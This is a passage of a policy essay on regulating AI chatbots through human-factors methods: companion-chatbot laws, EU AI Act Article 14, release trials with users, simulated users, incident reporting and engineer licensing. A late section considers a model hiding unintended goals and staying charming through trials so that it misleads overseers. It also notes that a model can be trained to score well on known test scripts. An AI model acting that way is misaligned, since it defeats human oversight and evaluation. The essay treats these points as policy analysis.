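| Disclosure | A notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | A notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human |
| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and referral to a crisis service | A published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service |
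| Age rules | None | For known minors, a break reminder every three hours and limits on sexual content |
| Reporting | None | Annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 |
| Testing with users before release | None | None |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | People who suffer an injury can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Operators comply with the three-hour reminder requirement by showing the reminder, whether or not anyone takes a break. Like the card that told Fiat Chrysler's customers to check for the letter "P", the reminder relies on users to act on a message. Someone with a delusion about a chatbot may already know that it is software, so being reminded of that may not help.

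The requirements for crisis protocols are stricter. A company would be wise to test its efforts to detect suicidal thoughts so that it can show they are reasonable. California also requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. But the main number they must report is how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number could rise because detection improved, because more users were in crisis or because of false alarms, and it doesn't show whether anyone called.

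California's legislature considered stronger measures. An early version of SB 243 would have stopped operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, as slot machines do. A related bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Companies would have needed evidence before release that a chatbot met this standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, warning that it could amount to a complete ban on minors' use of these tools.

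Washington State passed a law in 2026, HB 2225, that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires notices and a crisis protocol, and it prohibits manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, such as excessive praise meant to create emotional attachment. This prohibition is closer to human factors than a reminder is, because it concerns how the chatbot behaves throughout a conversation. A company can hardly tell whether its model praises children excessively without examining many conversations, but the law prohibits the result and lets the company decide how to check for it.

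In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm before and after release. The orders did not require the companies to do any testing. The following month, two senators introduced the GUARD Act, which proposed age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors. Like Character.AI's own ban, it would have kept children away from the product without requiring a better design for adults.

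### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring human factors work, but for a different group of products. Article 14 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and it expressly covers the human-machine interface. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

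The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A frontier lab that sells a general-purpose model doesn't become the provider of a high-risk system merely because a customer builds a hiring tool on it, but it would if it sold such a tool itself.

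Take a tool that ranks job applicants. Its provider would go through roughly these steps:

1. Identify the risks, including the risk that recruiters accept a bad ranking, and test the system against measures chosen in advance.
2. Build in controls for oversight, such as a way to see the reasons for a ranking and overrule it.
3. Describe the oversight measures in the technical file and explain them in the instructions.
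4. Assess whether the system complies, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark.

The provider of a hiring tool makes this assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, and AI in regulated products generally goes through those products' existing checks. National authorities can demand the technical file and take a noncompliant system off the market. Fines for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

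Article 14 does not specify how to show that oversight is effective, so a provider could put a warning about automation bias on the screen and claim that this is enough. A better test would give recruiters rankings with some deliberate mistakes and count how many they caught, with and without the tool's advice. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, an AI's suggestions made people worse at catching its errors, and a warning alone probably would not fix that. European technical standards could make such a test the normal method, because providers that follow the standards are presumed to comply with the law, as makers of medical devices are.

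The EU postponed the rules partly because those standards were late. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Aviation regulators made a similar allowance for modified aircraft, and the 737 MAX showed that the definition of a change can matter a great deal.

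Article 14 therefore legally requires providers to design for the user and to pass a check before sale, although they often do the check themselves. It doesn't require a human factors specialist or a test with representative users, and it doesn't cover most companion chatbots. The Act bans some seriously harmful manipulation, but its main rule for ordinary chatbots is that people must know they are dealing with AI.

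### The British proposals

Britain began with rules on content. In February 2026 Keir Starmer's government said it would bring all chatbots under the parts of the Online Safety Act that deal with illegal material. Those parts require companies to assess and reduce the risks from such material, but a chatbot can flatter someone into a delusion without producing anything illegal.

Proposals for product-style testing would go further by making companies check a chatbot's safety before people use it. The amount of human factors work required would depend on who takes part in the tests. If a company can satisfy the rule by sending prompts to a model and grading the answers, it will learn very little about what people do after reading them. A rule modeled on the FDA's validation tests would need representative users, including people likely to be vulnerable, and a regulator able to reject bad results.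 But researchers couldn't ethically expose suicidal people to a chatbot they suspected was dangerous, so they would still need simulated users for the worst cases.

In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The proposals therefore create no legal duties yet.

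Burnham's own priority was that nations agree humans must always keep control of AI, according to a statement that the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

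Human control is partly a human factors problem, because a person with the authority to stop a system may not notice in time that it needs stopping. The independent checks could include tests of whether overseers notice problems in time, but a principle that humans must remain in control doesn't require anyone to run those tests. Burnham was also mainly concerned with systems more powerful than the companion apps behind the lawsuits.

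### Objections about speech and innovation

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's whole case. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company reasoned that courts have often dismissed claims that blame a film, game or song for a suicide, and that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* worried about holding creators liable for the behavior of a tiny fraction of their audience.

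Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government that even if the output is speech, the Constitution may not protect it, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A federal judge in California has ruled that algorithms predicting which posts will interest a user are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. That ruling may not help much in cases about chatbots, because writing sentences is more like speaking than choosing posts is.

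Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas works well for age checks, memory and break reminders, but badly for sycophancy, where the defect is in the answers themselves. A law restricting when a chatbot may agree with a user would raise a serious free-speech problem. A duty to test how people respond and report the results would raise a smaller one, though the serious problem would return if a regulator blocked a model because of what it wrote.

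Lawsuits could hold back innovation by destroying useful products along with harmful ones. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he also thinks early rulings like Conway's might give plaintiffs false hope. Character.AI's bankruptcy gives the worry some support, at least for smaller companies. Unpredictable damages are also a crude way to set a safety standard, because a company learns what it should have done only after someone has died.

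That is also an argument for testing rules, which would tell companies in advance what evidence they need. The amount of testing required would have to be in proportion to the change being made. Labs change their models far more often than manufacturers change infusion pumps, and a full user trial for every small update would delay improvements as well as mistakes. The FDA faces the same problem and asks for new test data mainly when a change could affect a critical task.

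Weak evidence about harm is a good reason to hesitate before banning a product or requiring a reminder that may do nothing. It is a weaker objection to laws that require testing, because companies have the users, transcripts and models that researchers would need to find out whether the products cause harm.

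## Which of the old levers could work on frontier AI labs

The FDA can keep an infusion pump off the market until its manufacturer shows that nurses can use it safely. No American regulator has a general power to do the same with a chatbot, and a chatbot would be harder to test than a pump.

### Why a chatbot is harder to regulate than a pump

| Feature of frontier models | What it weakens | Why |
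|---|---|---|
| No fixed intended use | The list of critical tasks behind a validation test | People use the same chatbot for tax questions, computer code and comfort after a divorce |
| A very wide range of users | Recruiting a small sample from each user group | Nobody can list all the groups |
| Frequent updates | Approval of a finished design | The model that people use next month may not be the one the lab tested |
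| Trained behavior | Checking a drawing against a standard | Engineers do not write the model's answers, so they have no drawing to check |
| Harms that are hard to attribute | Accident investigations and lawsuits | A user's delusion may have several causes and grow over months |
| No licensing authority | The release gate | A lab can release a model without anyone's approval |

The lack of a fixed use also limits which rules apply. Medical device rules do not cover general-purpose chatbots because companies do not market them as medical products, as *Technological folie à deux* (2025) points out, even though many people turn to them for emotional support.

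The range of users matters because the same answer can be harmless to one person and ruinous to another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) includes a scale for how likely advice is to harm the person who asked for it. Advice to take on a large debt gets the worst rating if the person has no income.

Congress could create a licensing authority, but the other differences would remain, and they affect what any authority could sensibly ask for.

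### A release test with 2,000 people

Some researchers already want labs to test models with people. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues that standard tests miss harms that develop over long use, partly because those tests are static and treat all users alike. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes testing the person and the model together, though its subject is how much a model helps people who want to do harm.

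Suppose a lab has trained an update to be warmer and to remember more about its users. It worries that some people will withdraw from their friends, and it wants to catch this even if it happens to only 0.15% of users. Using the detection formula from the infusion pump example, the lab needs enough participants, *n*, that

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^*n* ≥ 0.95

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9985 ≈ 1,996

With about 2,000 representative users, then, the lab has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. On average it would see three. The test might go like this:

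1. The lab writes down which harms it will look for and what result would stop the release.
2. It recruits 2,000 people who resemble its users in age, language and how much they use the product. Clinicians screen them and stay available throughout.
3. Participants use the new model for four weeks as they normally would.
4. Researchers ask about sleep, friendships and decisions, as well as whether people liked the model.
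5. They interview everyone who seems worse off and, with permission, read the conversations.

One case would not prove that the update was responsible, since some people drift away from their friends in any month. The lab could give other participants the old model and compare the two groups, but detecting a rare harm this way takes many participants. If the update doubled the rate from 0.15% to 0.30%, the lab would need roughly 16,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The interviews need far fewer people. As with the pump's purge screen, a few who can explain what went wrong may be enough to justify a change.

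A lab could afford a trial of 2,000 people. At the $15 an hour that Shi and colleagues paid, five minutes a day for four weeks would cost $35 a person, or $70,000 in total, plus the cost of researchers and clinicians. Google DeepMind recruited five times as many people for its manipulation studies. A lab would probably mind the four-week delay more than the cost.

### Monitoring and simulated users

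A harm that affects one user in 100,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing in this test. Among 800 million weekly users, it would affect 8,000 people. A four-week trial also misses harms that take a year to develop, and people in serious trouble may not volunteer for it. So the lab has to keep checking for harm after release. Automated searches of conversations would help, but conversations rarely show what a person did next. The lab would also need to survey some users and give families and doctors a way to report problems.

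For the most dangerous situations, labs use simulated users, which are language models that play a person. They cost little and nobody gets hurt. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) built scenarios from real cases of suicide, psychosis and other harms, and ran them on four models for a total of 157,054 conversation turns. It collected 51,693 harmful responses, more than any ethics committee would allow from people in crisis, and sorted them into 15 types of failure.

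Simulated users are easier for AI agents to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American English and Indian English, and they exposed different failures from those real people ran into.

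Both comparisons used practical tasks, such as retail customer service, and the gap between simulated and real users could be smaller or larger in conversations about grief. Simulations can show what a model will say to someone who claims to be desperate. But simulated users have no lives outside the conversation, so researchers have to study real people to learn what happens afterward, such as whether they neglect their friends or lose sleep.

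### When an update needs new evidence

Requiring a four-week trial before every small fix would keep bad models in use longer. Aviation and medicine both exempt some changes from the need for new evidence. Aviation does this through section 21.101, and the FDA does it by asking whether a change could affect a critical task. Neither approach fits a model well, because adjusting one reward signal may alter its answers on every subject. OpenAI's sycophantic update combined several changes that had each looked good alone.

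Measuring how much the model's behavior has changed would make more sense. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) shows one way to do this. A clinical psychologist designed 14 difficult conversations, and the researchers sent the same scripted messages to three OpenAI models, so any difference in the replies came from the models. The weakness is that a scripted user doesn't react. If the model starts to flatter, the next message stays the same, so the conversation can't escalate.

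A lab could combine scripts with trials roughly as follows.

| Change | Evidence before release |
|---|---|
| Going back to a model that has already passed | None, so that the lab can undo a mistake quickly |
| A small fix that leaves replies to the scripts much the same | The scripted conversations |
| A new reward signal based on users' ratings, or a clear shift in warmth or agreement | A trial with users that focuses on the change |
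| A new base model, a voice, long-term memory or a version for children | A full trial |

The lab should compare each update with the last model that went through a full trial. If it compares each update only with the one before, twenty small changes can all pass and add up to a very different product. FAA staff had this worry about pilot training for the 737 MAX. Somebody outside the lab should also choose some of the scripts and keep them secret, because a lab can train a model to do well on scripts it knows.

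### Who could require the test

The federal government doesn't require such a test now, but it has begun to set up pre-release checks for other dangers. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. If a model is capable enough, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it.

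The order says it creates no mandatory licensing, and according to Just Security the president could not have created any without authority from Congress. In practice, labs may have less choice. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the system voluntary "in name only". It is hard to tell from outside how voluntary the system is. The administration had still not published its framework by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

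Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports the general idea. Rozenshtein, a law professor, quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block a model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favoritism.

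These measures are mostly about cyberattacks, other severe dangers and loss of control. They still matter for human factors, because once companies need approval, a regulator can ask for more evidence. Aircraft manufacturers needed approval for two-pilot crews, so they did workload studies decades before the rule on pilot error. Adding a user trial to an existing approval process would be much easier than persuading Congress to create one for user trials alone.

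### Conditions in purchase contracts

A large customer, such as a hospital group, a school district or a federal agency, could set conditions for buying a chatbot without waiting for Congress to act. It could require the lab to report the results of a test with people like the customer's own staff, give notice before changing the model, and keep the old version running until the customer had accepted the evidence for the new one.

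Human factors first became compulsory through customers' contracts. For this to work on AI labs, the customer would have to require the same work from every bidder, as the Navy did, or the careful bidders would lose on price.

A military program office could already cite MIL-STD-46855A in a contract for an AI system. In July 2025 President Trump directed agencies to put terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality into their contracts for language models, so the government accepts that a contract can govern how a model answers. But using contracts to demand evidence about users is still more of an idea than a program, and it has no step-by-step guide like the one English wrote for the Navy.

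Pressure from buyers also protects only some of the people who need it. A hospital will test whether nurses catch a chatbot's mistakes, but a lonely teenager with a free account has no institution to test it for them. And a powerful buyer may use its influence badly or not at all. The Navy accepted the touch screens on the USS John S. McCain, and Rozenshtein mentions a Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic that the company was fighting in court.

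### Confidential reports and independent investigators

Fitts and Jones got hundreds of pilots to describe their mistakes by keeping the accounts anonymous. American aviation still works partly this way, with NASA collecting confidential safety reports on the FAA's behalf. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this system in its chapter on reporting harm from AI.

Several proposals would adapt the aviation model:

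- *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating reports from legal liability, and investigators from both companies and regulators. Otherwise, it warns, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicize them.
- *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to a European aviation regulation that combines a duty to report with fair treatment of the person reporting, and suggests the same for serious incidents under the EU's AI Act.
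- *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would have companies report any event that weakens a claim they have made about a system's safety. A government agency could then examine the system itself.

The last idea would suit chatbots well. If a lab has claimed its model steers people in crisis toward help, every conversation in which the model failed to would count as an incident, even if the person was fine. The lab would also report near misses, such as an update it withdrew within days. Investigators would need the training records and trial results, and the authority to publish what they found, so the public needn't rely on a lab's own account.

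Existing systems fall short of this. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists several public forms and databases for AI incidents, including one that relies on news reports and so would miss any incident that never reached a journalist. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires companies to report certain serious incidents, but it is aimed at catastrophes. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state still needs to make sure it receives enough information about them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Saxena reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that a congressional bill with incident reporting and outside audits had not reached the House floor.

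The federal task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, is building a system for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its tone is quite unlike NASA's. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The threat may lead labs to promptly report incidents that would come out anyway, but it is less likely to encourage an employee to report that a test looked odd.

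Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Families suing a lab would want the same reports, and a rule that shields those reports could protect a careless company. One compromise is to protect the report and its author but leave the underlying conversations and test results available to courts.

Privacy is a harder problem. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends fixed categories instead of written accounts, since a conversation with a chatbot can reveal a great deal about someone. But the wartime reports were valuable because they described what happened. A checked box for "wrong control," for example, would have left out the fact that the flight engineer was sitting backward.

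### Licensing AI engineers

Law professor Chinmayi Sharma would put the duty on individual engineers. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes that only licensed engineers be allowed to build AI, just as only licensed doctors may practice medicine. Congress or the states would have to pass a law, and a body of AI engineers would then set the entry requirements, write a binding code of practice and discipline people who broke it. Courts would judge engineers by the profession's own standards. A senior engineer would put an official stamp of approval on the final product. Her longer article, *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), would require a license only for people who build commercial products.

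Licensing is attractive because it would let an engineer refuse an order. A manager who insisted on skipping a test would be asking the engineer to risk their career and exposing the company to a lawsuit. A professional board might also have given the Boeing employees who reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA somewhere to turn when they came under pressure.

A witness mentioned the licensing proposal at a Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. But no such license exists, and there is little historical reason to start with one, since a license for designers was not decisive in any of the four industries.

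The legal standard is also a problem. If courts judge engineers by what the profession usually does, and labs usually skip trials with users, an engineer who skips one has met the standard. The licensing body would have to require the trials first. Choi notes in *AI Malpractice* that there is little agreement on what duties people who build AI should have. Sharma replies that professional standards start crude and improve, and that even a low floor rules out the worst practices. That's fair, though it suggests licensing would help most after other levers had established what good practice is.

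### What a lab could do without a mandate

A lab could immediately give its interaction researchers the authority to block a release. Specialists who can only advise can be ignored, as happened with Grether's altimeter findings and the complaint about the Boeing 767's knobs. But specialists are sometimes wrong, as Grether came to suspect they were about the artificial horizon, so an unlimited veto would sometimes stop a good product.

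A limited hold would avoid most of that risk. A tester who thinks something is wrong with a model's behavior could delay its launch for, say, a week while researchers design a test for the concern. An executive could overrule the hold only by giving reasons in writing. In April 2025, this would have given OpenAI's uneasy testers time to work out that the problem was flattery. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a launch, but outsiders can't check how often they have.

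The second change, one of Perrow's remedies, is to seat researchers with the teams that train models. The best precedent is the Comanche program, where having soldiers at the contractor's plant sped up a design change. A researcher who sat in when a lab chose its reward signals could have asked what a thumbs-up measures. But early involvement isn't enough by itself, as Boeing's specialists found on the 767.

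Under rotation, which Perrow also recommended, model trainers would watch users for a few months and interaction researchers would help with training. There is little evidence that rotation works, and the frequent job changes among Navy officers are a warning. A lab should return people to their old teams afterward, so that they have to deal with the consequences of what they approved.

All of these changes depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the lab, and that goodwill can end, as it did for the Air Force's psychologists in 1958. Outside auditors could make the changes a little more durable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. The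 pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, but a lab could ask its auditor to count the holds that testers placed and those that executives overruled.

### Models that act on their own

People who worry most about advanced AI may think none of this addresses the danger they have in mind, which is a system that pursues goals nobody intended, perhaps while concealing them. Such a model could be charming and helpful throughout a four-week trial, so interaction research wouldn't detect it. Studying lonely users also takes researchers away from studying deception by models.

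This is largely right about user trials but less convincing about the field as a whole, because many safeguards against such a system depend on a person to read an alert, approve an action or decide to shut something down. The experiment by Shi and colleagues showed how an AI's advice can weaken that check. Even though MCAS had no goals of its own, the pilots could not work out in time what it was doing. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight", and somebody will have to measure whether that oversight works.

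Better screens and better-rested staff will not solve the problem if a system can mislead any reviewer. In that case, labs will need methods that don't depend on human judgment.

### The advantage to large firms

Cessna complained that the cockpit rule would force it to hire specialists, and a small AI company could make the same complaint about a trial with 2,000 people. Sharma argues that licensing companies or products entrenches dominant firms, whereas a licensed engineer could leave and start a competitor.

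The usual answer to the cost of testing is to exempt small firms. This mostly works for frontier models, because a company that can afford to train one can afford $70,000 for participants. It works less well for companies that build products on other companies' models. Character.AI was far smaller than Google or OpenAI, yet the lawsuits against it allege some of the worst harms. An exemption based on company size would have covered it.

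The number of users and the kind of product would be better guides. A companion app for teenagers should need a trial even if only ten people made it, while a tool that sorts invoices may need none. A small firm could rely on the lab's trial for the parts it hasn't changed, much as aircraft manufacturers submit statements of similarity. Trials would still cost small firms more in proportion to their income, and some useful products would arrive late or never.

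### Rules that lag behind the models

The American rule came 17 years after the FAA team's report on cockpits. Even during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait, labs could replace their models several times. Singer and colleagues write that a government that acts early may lock in a policy that doesn't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Sharma adds that a regulation can require a test but doesn't easily distinguish a good test from a perfunctory one.

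Some of the old rules lasted longer than others. MIL-STD-1472's force limits were based on existing hardware and became outdated. The FDA's design controls, which required companies to test devices with users but let them choose the method, lasted from 1996 to 2026, while devices went from push buttons to touchscreens and software. A rule requiring labs to show how a model affects the people who use it could also last, because people's habits of trust change more slowly than the models do. An agency could then cover sample sizes, scripts and simulated users in guidance that it could revise every year.

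Companies can more easily satisfy open-ended rules with paperwork alone, as the FDA found when its inspectors could judge only a company's procedures. The regulator would need staff who could tell from a trial plan that the trial would be too easy, and it would have to compete with the labs to hire them.
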